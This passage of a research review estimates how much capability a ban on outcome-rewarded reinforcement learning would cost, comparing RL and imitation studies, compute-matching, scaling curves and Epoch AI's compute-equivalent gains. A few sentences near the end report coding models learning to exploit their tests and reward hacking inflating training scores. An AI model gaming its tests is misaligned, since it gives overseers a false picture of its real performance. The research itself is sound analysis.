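Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reached a different conclusion about RL's effect on range. The Harvard team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. It then tried RL alone, imitation alone, and imitation followed by RL on each copy. The training problems came from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 solutions per problem. One imitation arm used a single solution for each problem, and another used all of them.

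On grade-school mathematics, RL worked surprisingly early. It raised the one-attempt score of a copy that had read only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, the comparison with imitation depended on the number of solutions:

- With one solution per problem, RL beat imitation at one attempt and roughly tied with it at 8 and 32 attempts.
- With about 23 solutions per problem, imitation matched RL at one attempt and beat it at 8 and 32. Imitation followed by RL gave the best one-attempt score of all.

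Under a ban, then, a developer with many good solutions per problem would lose only the improvement that RL adds on top of imitation, while a developer with a single solution per problem would lose more. Bansal and colleagues consider the single-solution case more realistic, because getting many high-quality solutions usually requires expensive human work or a frontier model.

RL did worse on the harder MATH problems, where it fell short of imitation followed by RL at every stage of pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining brought RL up to the level of imitation. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores but not its gain from RL. The capability lost to a ban on a given task may therefore depend on how much relevant text the base model was trained on, and a developer could increase that amount with the compute it no longer uses for RL.

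Bansal and colleagues reproduced the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, but only when RL came after imitation on the same problems. RL applied directly to a base model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. They suggest that once a model has been trained on the solutions, RL finds little that is new and only refines what the model has already learned.

That explanation doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to RL. Two other differences could matter more. The Harvard team stopped at 32 attempts, while the crossover in the other study often came at a hundred or more, so the team could have missed a similar crossover. The Harvard models also started out very weak, and a model that solves 2% of problems has more left that it could learn to solve than a 32-billion-parameter model already well trained in mathematics.

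The two groups tested their models on problems much like those in training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the rules between training and testing, using an 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that accepts images as well as text. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a text description of the cards, the starting model solved 11.5% of the changed problems. RL raised this to 15.0%, and further imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task where the wording of directions changed, the starting model scored 80.8%. RL raised this to 91.8%, and imitation lowered it to 1.3%.

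These results suggest that a ban could reduce performance on unfamiliar work by more than a standard benchmark would show. But the imitation arm was at an unusual disadvantage because all its examples followed one version of the rule. A sensible developer under a ban would vary the rules in its examples, just as an unrestricted developer varies its training tasks.

### What equal computation means

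The Harvard team trained every model until its score stopped improving. This is a reasonable way to measure how far each method can go, but it ignores training time. Imitation took a few hours, while RL took several days, about as long as pretraining. With the same compute budget, a developer restricted to imitation would have days of computation left over.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, show how much the matching rule can affect a result. Their method, from Nvidia, applies reinforcement learning during pretraining. The model reads part of a document, writes a short chain of reasoning, and then predicts the next token. The reward is

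r = log p(next token | text and reasoning) − log q(next token | text alone),

where p is the model's prediction and q is the prediction of a slowly updated copy that does no reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers applied this to Qwen3-1.7B using 170 million tokens of text. The simplest comparison gives another copy the same 170 million tokens of ordinary pretraining. But the RLP model wrote 16 chains of reasoning for each document, and the ordinary copy wrote none. To equalise computation, the team estimated RLP's cost in tokens as

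(chains per document × tokens per sequence × documents per step × steps) + input tokens.

Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 documents per step and 16 chains per document, which produced about 1.6 million sequences. A document averaged about 1,660 tokens, and a chain could run to 2,048. Counting both for each sequence gives about 6 billion tokens, the figure the researchers used. The computation-matched copy therefore read 35 times as much text as the token-matched one.

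| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B | Text read | Average score on mathematics and science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 34.19 |
| Ordinary pretraining, equal input tokens | 170 million tokens | 35.01 |
| Ordinary pretraining, equal computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.04 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.36 |

RLP's lead shrinks from 8.4 points to 5.3 when computation is equal, and from 12.7 to 5.9 on the mathematics tests alone. Reporting only the unequal comparison would overstate RLP's advantage, because part of it came from using more computation.

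Even the second comparison may favor RLP. Ordinary pretraining used batches of 6 million tokens, so the 170-million-token copy received only about 28 updates and the 6-billion-token copy about 1,000. Both used a maximum learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same as RLP's, while the Harvard team's pretraining peaked at a rate 400 times higher. A lower rate makes sense for a model that has already finished pretraining, but the baseline may have learned less from its text than a tuned run would have. Token counts are also only a rough measure of computation, because training on a token takes more computation than generating one.

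Bansal and colleagues found another reason why "equal computation" is hard to define. They ran RL with 5 and with 64 attempts per problem and got similar final scores, although the larger setting generated almost 13 times as much text per problem. A researcher who matches imitation to an efficient RL run therefore gives it much less computation than one who matches it to a wasteful run. For a fair comparison, each method should use the settings that reach good scores with the least computation.

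Later training also narrows gaps that appear partway through. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave their models identical fine-tuning and outcome-rewarded RL after pretraining. In a longer run on 1 billion tokens, RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. In a 12-billion-parameter model, a lead of 18.5 points fell to 2.8. An ablation at one stage of training can therefore overstate how much capability the finished model will lose.

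RLP also falls between the two regimes. Its reward depends on a single predicted token and needs no answer key, so a rule against rewarding task results might well permit it. If so, a restricted developer could use it, and its advantage over extra pretraining is a reason to expect that developer to lose somewhat less capability.

### Gains that need no correct reward

Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to outcome rewards has little to do with the outcomes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced almost three quarters of that gain. The researchers trace much of the effect to the model's existing habit of reasoning by writing out computer code, which training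 strengthened even when the rewards were random. Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

If a meaningless reward can bring out the habit, training on a modest set of examples probably can too. A study that reports only a before-and-after gain on a Qwen model may therefore overstate how much capability a ban on outcome-rewarded training would remove.

Contaminated tests are a related worry. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each of those 500 problems, and the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It never did so on problems published after its release. A model that has memorised a test can improve on it by learning to recall, which would make both RL and imitation look better than they are and could distort the gap in either direction. The Qwen2.5 results on MATH in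 this literature, including DeepSeek's, are therefore somewhat suspect. The programming results are safer because Yue and colleagues used 279 LiveCodeBench problems dated from August 2024 to January 2025, most of them newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

Random variation between runs can also produce or hide an effect. For model copies with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, Bansal and colleagues found that RL succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. Their main results for that range come from runs that worked. In the pair of runs they show for 4 billion tokens, the training rewards looked almost identical, but the failed run's score on held-out problems stalled at the level a model earns for correct formatting alone. So RL can work after only 4 billion tokens, but a developer would have to pay for some failed runs.

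Weak baselines matter at least as much, because imitation can be done well or badly. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an example counts equally. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, instead weight each token by how plausible the original model found it, so that training pushes less hard towards text that the model would hardly ever write. The loss for an example is

−Σ mₜ log π(yₜ),

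where yₜ is the token at position t, π is the probability the model being trained gives it, and mₜ is a weight computed from a frozen copy of the original model. In the simplest version, mₜ is the probability that the frozen copy gave to the same token.

The effect can be large compared with the disputed gaps between RL and imitation. On medical examination questions, LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4% before fine-tuning, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and 35.8% with the weights, so a better loss more than doubled the gain from the same data. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the weights from the frozen model instead of the model being trained raised pass@16 by 14.8 points. Someone comparing carefully tuned RL with ordinary fine-tuning could easily mistake the effect of a poor imitation recipe for a limit of imitation. Wang and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned models made better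 starting points for RL, so the unrestricted developer benefits too, and the gap shrinks by less than the gain in imitation.

### Who taught the imitator

Li and Liu argue that a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with RL is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations came from. For the alignment tax, it matters most whether outcome-rewarded training helped produce them.

Let U be the score of a copy trained on outcomes, D the score of a copy that imitates an outcome-trained teacher, and H the score of a copy that imitates a teacher permitted under the rule. The gap that matters for an industry-wide ban is

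U − H = (U − D) + (D − H).

Most distillation studies report U − D, which was 47.0 − 72.6 = −25.6 points in DeepSeek's test on AIME. The tax also includes D − H, the student's gain from its teacher's outcome training, so it could be positive if D − H exceeds 25.6 points. Researchers could measure D − H by training two copies of one base model to imitate the same teacher, one on examples the teacher wrote before its RL stage and the other on examples it wrote afterward.

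The same problem affects the most favourable result for imitation in software engineering. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents by supervised fine-tuning alone and compared the cost of reaching a given score, whereas most studies compare scores. They report that their method is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning at equal performance, mainly comparing it with the open system SkyRL. Both groups' 32-billion-parameter models started from Qwen3-32B.

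This is the right form of comparison for estimating the budget multiplier m, and taken literally, it gives an m of about 0.04. The method also avoids running tests on the teacher's work. Instead, the researchers check how closely the teacher's change to a code repository agrees with a later attempt to reproduce it from a written description.

But the teachers were GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, from Z.ai, which had trained its GLM models with large-scale RL. The cost comparison includes writing the examples and training on them, but not creating the teachers. Qwen3-32B had also been through outcome-rewarded RL before either group trained it further. The result shows that copying an agent's skill is much cheaper than producing it again by RL, but under a ban there would be no such agent to copy.

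| Comparison | Who wrote the demonstrations | What the researchers equalised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32 billion parameters | R1, after outcome-rewarded RL | Base model | Imitation ahead by 25.6 points on AIME |
| Bansal and colleagues, 1 billion, one solution per problem | A language model, filtered by final answer | Base model and problems; trained to convergence | RL ahead at one attempt, about level at 8 and 32 |
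| Bansal and colleagues, 1 billion, about 23 solutions | The same | The same | Level at one attempt, imitation ahead at 8 and 32 |
| Chu and colleagues, 11 billion | Correct solutions under the training rule | Starting model and task | RL ahead after the rule changed |
| Shen and colleagues, 32 billion | GLM models, after outcome-rewarded RL | Score | Imitation about 26 times cheaper |

In the two comparisons in the table where imitation most clearly won, it relied on an outcome-trained teacher. The teacher had less influence in the Harvard study, but the answers still mattered because Nvidia built OpenMathInstruct by having a language model write solutions and keeping those that reached the expected answer. A ban that also covered fine-tuning on selected successes would exclude those examples.

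Even a supposedly restricted model can pick up the effects of outcome training from its pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used to pretrain V3-Base included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Web text gathered today contains far more output from reasoning models than it did then. A base model pretrained on text from before late 2024 would be a cleaner starting point for an ablation, although it would know less about recent events and software.

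Whether this inheritance counts as an error depends on who has to follow the rule. If one country bans outcome-rewarded training while developers elsewhere release strong open models, its developers could still learn from those models, unless the rule forbids that too. The relevant gap for them is closer to U − D, and DeepSeek's small-model experiment suggests they might lose little capability, at least up to the level of the best available teacher. They would still have trouble surpassing the foreign models they copied.

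### Which designs bear on a ban

None of the studies above meets the conditions of the ideal experiment, which include demonstrations free of outcome training and equal total budgets.

The DeepMind experiment on grade-school mathematics, described earlier, used demonstrations written by people, which come closest to those available under a ban. Its unrestricted developer could also use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The 9.9-point loss at one attempt is therefore better evidence about a ban than DeepSeek's 25.6-point gain from imitation, even though the model and the problems are far older. But the experiment did not equalise computation.

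Chu and colleagues' rule-change tests are also relevant to a ban, mainly because they show that familiar tests may miss the loss. The Harvard comparison is informative about a rule that still lets developers select examples by their answers. The single-solution and 23-solution arms show how much the loss depends on the supply of good examples. Studies that compare only a base model with its RL-trained version, as Yue and colleagues did, cannot measure the loss, but they can show which kinds of problem the RL version no longer solves.

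Research on better rewards often has no bearing on a ban, even though its headline results may seem relevant. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence, as a detective or a doctor does. One version of each model was rewarded only for correct answers. The other was rewarded with the average of three scores: whether the answer was correct, how much of the evidence the reasoning covered, and whether the reasoning ran from the evidence to the explanation. On 11 tasks outside training, the models trained with the combined reward beat the original models by 7.4 points on average and the correctness-only versions by 2.7.

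Those figures imply that rewarding correctness alone added about 4.7 points, and that rewarding the reasoning as well added more. They do not show what a model would lose without the correctness reward, since both trained versions had it. Testing a process-reward rule would require a version that keeps the two reasoning scores and drops the answer score. It would also require a different judge, because the one used here, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had itself learned to reason partly through outcome rewards, which probably influenced how it scores arguments.

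Mathematics and code also leave out the kind of task where imitation helps least. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast world events, using about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They chose RL partly because forecasting is hard for people, so detailed and correct examples are hard to obtain, while the eventual answer is easy to look up. Their model became competitive with much larger proprietary models.

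Earlier work on forecasting used supervised fine-tuning, but on reasoning that had led to better predictions than the prediction markets made. Because those examples were selected by outcome, a strict ban would forbid that method too. Developers could then train only on the written reasoning of skilled human forecasters, chosen for how sound it looks before anyone knows the answer. An ablation that trained a second copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on such reasoning would show how much a ban reduces capability in a field where answers are plentiful but few people can write the reasoning. The loss could be much larger than in school mathematics, where millions of good worked solutions already exist.

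## From small open runs to frontier scale

Most of the ablations above used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on short problems with checkable answers. Frontier developers train much larger models for longer, on tasks that take many actions. A gap measured at small scale predicts the gap at frontier scale only if both learning curves keep their shape in between. The most thorough test of such predictions extrapolated by less than threefold in compute, while the frontier is closer to a thousandfold away.

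### The distance in numbers

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical academic setup. It trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on about 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 RL steps, with each answer capped at 16,384 tokens. At the other extreme, the code-editor company Cursor built Composer 2 by further pretraining and then large-scale RL on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token.

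*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a Meta-led study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, is the best public reference for RL compute. A run that tested one design choice took about 4,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run took 100,000. They note that DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, which they put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. (Epoch AI's 20% estimate was for R1, not R1-Zero, and counted arithmetic operations.) If the 3.75% figure is right, pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. A developer that now uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining a model of that class would use nearly 700 times as much as one of these design tests.

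| | Typical open ablation | Frontier-scale training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1–32 billion | about 1 trillion (Kimi K2.5) | 30–1,000 |
| RL compute | about 4,000 GPU-hours | about 2.7 million, if RL matches DeepSeek's pretraining | about 700 |
| Training tasks | about 50,000 | about 500,000, if a developer spends $1 billion at $2,000 a task | about 10 |
| Longest attempt | 16,000–32,000 tokens | about 400,000, for an agent taking 200 actions of 2,000 tokens | 12–25 |

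Only the first row has a published figure on both sides. The other frontier figures are rough calculations, and public data on episode length are especially scarce. The tasks also differ, because a mathematics problem with a known answer is much simpler than a working copy of a code repository.

### Fitting a curve to RL compute

Khatri and colleagues describe the score R after C GPU-hours of RL with an S-shaped curve:

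R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. Suppose R₀ is 15%, A is 65%, C_mid is 3,000 hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 3,000 hours and 60% after 27,000. If B is 2, it reaches 60% after 9,000.

To fit the curve, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and held out 1,000 of them. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out problem 16 times. The team discarded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise fast and irregularly. They then tried every ceiling from 45% to 80% in half-point steps, paired each with 100 midpoints, found the best B for each pair, and kept the curve with the smallest squared error. Three runs of the same recipe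 gave ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points, so the team treats differences of less than 2 points as noise.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the model followed the curve closely up to 100,000 hours. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger Meta model that activates 17 billion parameters at a time, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours correctly predicted the score up to 45,000 hours.

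The prediction depended heavily on the formula, though. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same first 50,000 hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the team dropped the first 5,000 hours from the fit, the prediction fell to 74%, but the real run was levelling off near 65%.

Several groups use a simpler, log-linear formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues fitted both this formula and the S-shaped one to their Qwen runs, and each had an average R² above 0.99. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding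 and planning, which are closer to the work that a restriction on outcome rewards would affect most.

### How the recipe changes the curve

The same model and data can produce quite different curves under different RL recipes. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The machines that write the attempts and the machines that update the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the higher precision reduces this mismatch. Replacing DAPO, a popular loss function, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Letting the two groups of machines work continuously, instead of taking turns, mainly made the curve steeper.

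Once the team had combined the best choices, reversing any one of them barely changed the performance ceiling but usually slowed progress toward it. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the model would need about 16% more compute to make 90% of its total gain.

Some options look worse in a short run and better in a long one. Larger batches and a higher answer limit (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) both slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because more than a tenth of the model's answers ran past the length limit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies RL agents other than language models, likewise found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all change with training compute, following power laws.

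So an open ablation can underestimate what an unrestricted developer would achieve because it used a mediocre RL recipe for a short time. The precision fix added 9 points, about as many as the 9.9 that the DeepMind team's solver lost when it was trained only by imitation. An open ablation could also underestimate a restricted developer, since nobody appears to have done a 400,000-hour tuning study for approval rewards or for imitation under a ban.

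### Larger models and better base models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how pretraining affects the returns to RL, because chess models are cheap enough to train many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied RL on puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Over 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted

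R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where L is the model's pretraining loss (its error at predicting the next token), N its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The first term says that a model with a lower pretraining loss scores higher after the same amount of RL. The second says how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds. That slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and depended only weakly on model size.

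Bansal and colleagues got a larger gain from RL when they added mathematical text to pretraining, but not when they quadrupled the model's size. The formula helps explain this, since both sizes were trained on the same 50 billion tokens. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern as in chess when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

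Frontier base models are pretrained on far more text than any of these, so RL may add more points to their scores than it does in small ablations. If so, a ban would lower scores more at larger scale, at least on tests that are hard enough. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues' stronger models approached the maximum score and their slopes shrank.

Model size measurably affects loss in agentic reinforcement learning. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a loss of the form K × N^(−α) plus a constant, where N is the parameter count, to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found α = 0.30 ± 0.04. A model ten times larger therefore has about half the reducible loss. A model a thousand times larger would have 10% to 17% of it, given the uncertainty in α. The researchers list any use of the fit at 70 billion parameters or more as unverified.

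Whether RL or imitation works better can depend on the base model, even among models of the same size. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on identical mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics RL helped one model and hurt the other. Imitation lowered Gemma's scores on every kind of task outside mathematics but raised some of Qwen's scores on knowledge and planning. On graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained by imitation beat both Qwen models trained by RL. Imitation probably suited Qwen better because a larger Qwen model wrote the demonstrations. An ablation on a single model family may therefore produce a ranking that doesn't hold for others.

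### Splitting a fixed budget

The loss under a ban depends on how well a developer can use the freed RL budget elsewhere. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The formula fitted to all their runs gives a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. If a ban moved that 28% into pretraining, pretraining compute would grow by about 39%. For the larger models, extra pretraining was often a better way than extra RL to raise pass@16, which matters on work where a developer can check many attempts.

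These shares come from a fitted simulation with compute budgets of up to 10²¹ operations. Meta used about 40,000 times the largest of those budgets to pretrain the model that Nvidia used for Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the RL share in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, using a model simple enough to analyse with equations. In the model, pretraining finds which directions in the data carry useful information. A student then makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row. Under supervised fine-tuning, it receives a correction after each decision, but a fraction ε of the corrections is wrong. Under RL, it learns only from attempts in which all T decisions were right. If each decision is right with probability P, an attempt succeeds with probability P^T. With six decisions, a student that guesses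 at random succeeds 1.6% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time on each decision succeeds 53% of the time.

The three stages share one budget. In suitable units,

5Mα + T(ξ_SFT + ξ_RL) ≤ budget,

where M is the number of pretraining updates, α the amount of pretraining data per dimension, and the two ξ terms the lengths of supervised fine-tuning and RL. The researchers searched for the best split at each budget. Pretraining took the largest share throughout. The RL share rose with the budget at first and then fell, because longer fine-tuning also improves the score that RL eventually reaches.

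They then compared the best results from three pipelines. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning and RL always came first. Fine-tuning without RL beat RL without fine-tuning at small budgets, when the student rarely earned a reward, but lost at larger budgets, when wrong corrections held fine-tuning back. This reversal is a reason to distrust small ablations, since fine-tuning could lead in a small experiment and fall behind RL in a larger one.

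Patel and colleagues' comparison is also suited to studying a ban, because each developer spends its whole budget as well as its rule allows. In their model the restricted developer always loses some capability, and with faulty corrections the gap may never close. In one version, if 30% of corrections are wrong and pretraining data are plentiful, a student trained only by fine-tuning ends up wrong on about 37% of its decisions however long it trains. But the comparison favours RL because its reward is always correct, whereas real graders make mistakes. The budget also leaves out the cost of obtaining corrections, which favours fine-tuning. The model is therefore more useful for showing how a ranking can reverse than for estimating the budget at which it would.

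### Developers that scaled RL on a fixed base

A few companies have raised RL compute on one large base model to levels that academic groups cannot afford. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company got a better coding model by scaling RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used before, until post-training took more compute than pretraining the base had. On a log-linear curve, a twentyfold increase in compute adds 1.3 times as many points as a tenfold increase.

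This shows that a developer can still find RL worthwhile when post-training takes more than half of the total compute, well above RL's 32% share in the best split for Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter chess model. Because the comparison is before-and-after, it does not show how much capability Cursor would have lost without RL.

Cursor's later models are harder to interpret. For Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code and found that a lower pretraining loss reliably led to a better agent after RL, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor puts 85% of its compute into additional training. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data for the extra pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the improvement came from RL. Cursor is now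 training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor would have less reason to pay for that if it expected unlimited returns from RL on a fixed base.

Two other reports describe steady gains. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from the coding-agent company Cognition, reports that the company's model kept improving with more training steps after Cognition greatly increased the number of RL environments. Cognition improved its data quality at the same time, so the results don't separate the two effects. It also noticed that the model had begun to overthink and to check its own work excessively. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported training scores for its Muse Spark model that rose log-linearly with RL steps. These scores include any gains from reward hacking.

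### Extrapolating a gap by three orders of magnitude

Suppose a research group trains an unrestricted and a restricted version of one base model. The unrestricted model leads by 4 points after 1,000 GPU-hours of post-training and by 5 points after 10,000. The group wants to know the gap at 10 million hours, three orders of magnitude further on. If the gap follows a straight line in the logarithm of compute, it grows by 1 point per tenfold increase:

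gap at 10 million = 5 + 3 × (5 − 4) = 8 points.

In general, the answer is four times the second gap minus three times the first, so any error in the second gap grows fourfold.

| Gap at 1,000 hours | Gap at 10,000 hours | Slope per tenfold increase | Predicted gap at 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | +2 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

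Small errors can move the answer between these rows. If each of the four scores has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points for each gap and about 7 points for the extrapolated gap. The estimate is then 8 ± 7 points, so a value below zero is within two standard deviations. To reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, the group would have to repeat all four runs about 50 times.

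An unrestricted developer can always copy the restricted recipe, so a real negative gap would mean only that the group's unrestricted recipe was no longer the best available at that scale.

Even with perfect measurements, the extrapolation could be wrong, because the gap may not follow the line. Suppose both models start at 15% and follow Khatri and colleagues' formula with B = 1 and a ceiling of 65%, but the midpoint is 3,070 hours for the unrestricted model and 5,035 for the restricted one. The gap is again 4.0 points at 1,000 hours and 5.0 at 10,000. At 10 million hours, both models are almost at their ceiling and the gap is about 0.01 points. If the restricted model's ceiling were lower, some gap would remain however much compute both models used.

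In the equal-ceiling case, the gap in points rises and then vanishes, but the restricted model always needs 1.64 times (5,035 / 3,070) as much post-training compute to match the unrestricted one. So a group with only small runs would do better to estimate this multiplier than to extrapolate the gap in points. The multiplier is constant here only because the two curves have the same shape and ceiling, which the group would have to check at three or more scales.

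### Which findings carry over

The direction of an effect transfers best when it has held across a wide range of scales. Better pretraining has made RL more productive in chess models with millions of parameters, in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model and, by Cursor's account, in a model with about a trillion. This is moderately good evidence that a ban would lower a frontier model's scores by more points than a small model's. Whether RL beats imitation is much less consistent across studies, and has varied with the base model, the demonstrations and, in Patel and colleagues' equations, the budget.

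If a small model learns to cheat or becomes unstable, a larger one may well do the same. OpenAI's coding models, for example, learned to exploit their tests much as Gemini 1.5 Flash did in *MONA*. But a small run that goes smoothly is weak evidence that a large one will. In Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly helped the larger Llama-4 Scout.

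The size of the gap between restricted and unrestricted training transfers worst from small runs to frontier scale. Nobody has published curves for both regimes on the same base model at enough scales to fit them, so a figure such as 9.9 points describes one model on one test. A developer could produce the two curves with runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours under each regime, or 222,000 GPU-hours in total. That is about half of what Khatri and colleagues used for tuning RL alone.

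## Gains of released reasoning models, measured in compute

Companies have released pairs of models that approximate this comparison at frontier scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which outsiders believe is its earlier chat model GPT-4o with added reasoning training. This training uses fine-tuning and RL to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The gap between the two models' scores roughly measures what the training added, but it is in benchmark points rather than compute, and it includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two releases.

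### Converting points into compute

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and used the ratio as the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of several non-reasoning models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
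2. Choose a reasoning model and its likely non-reasoning counterpart.
3. Find where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the pretraining compute at that point.
4. Divide by the compute that actually went into the non-reasoning model.

Here is an example with real scores and an invented curve. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 50.6% of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, correctly at one attempt, and that o1 answered 77.3%. Suppose the curve fitted to the GPT series is

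ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + 1.2 × log₁₀ C,

where s is the score and C is pretraining compute as a multiple of GPT-4o's. For GPT-4o, C is 1 and the left side is 0.02, so a = 0.02. For o1 the left side is 1.23. Solving for C gives log₁₀ C = (1.23 − 0.02) / 1.2, or about 1, so GPT-4o would have needed about ten times its pretraining compute to match o1.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the slope. A slope of 0.8 instead of 1.2 would give a gain of about 32x, and a slope of 2 would give 4x. The estimate also depends on the questions. The same invented curve gives very different factors for the GPQA results that OpenAI published by subject, although a proper fit would give each subject its own curve.

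| GPQA Diamond questions | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Equivalent pretraining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6 | 77.3 | 10 |
| Biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 2 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 7 |
| Physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 65 |

The conversion is least stable for scores near the maximum. If o1 had scored 96% instead of 94.8% on MATH, its equivalent compute would be about 70% higher at the same slope.

The method's last step divides by GPT-4o's actual compute, so if GPT-4o scores above the fitted curve, the method counts that advantage as a gain from reasoning. Epoch AI warns that the method may also underestimate the gain, because newer models on the curve had better pretraining algorithms as well as more compute, which makes compute look more productive than it was.

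The CEG is also not quite the budget multiplier m, because a ban frees the reasoning-training budget for more pretraining. If that budget is a fraction ρ of pretraining compute, then

m = CEG / (1 + ρ).

Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied most likely used less than 20% more compute than their counterparts, so a CEG of 10 implies an m of at least 8.3. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, the same CEG would imply an m of 5. For very large gains, Epoch AI says the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible, since there may not be enough text to train on.

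### About tenfold, on models of 2024 and 2025

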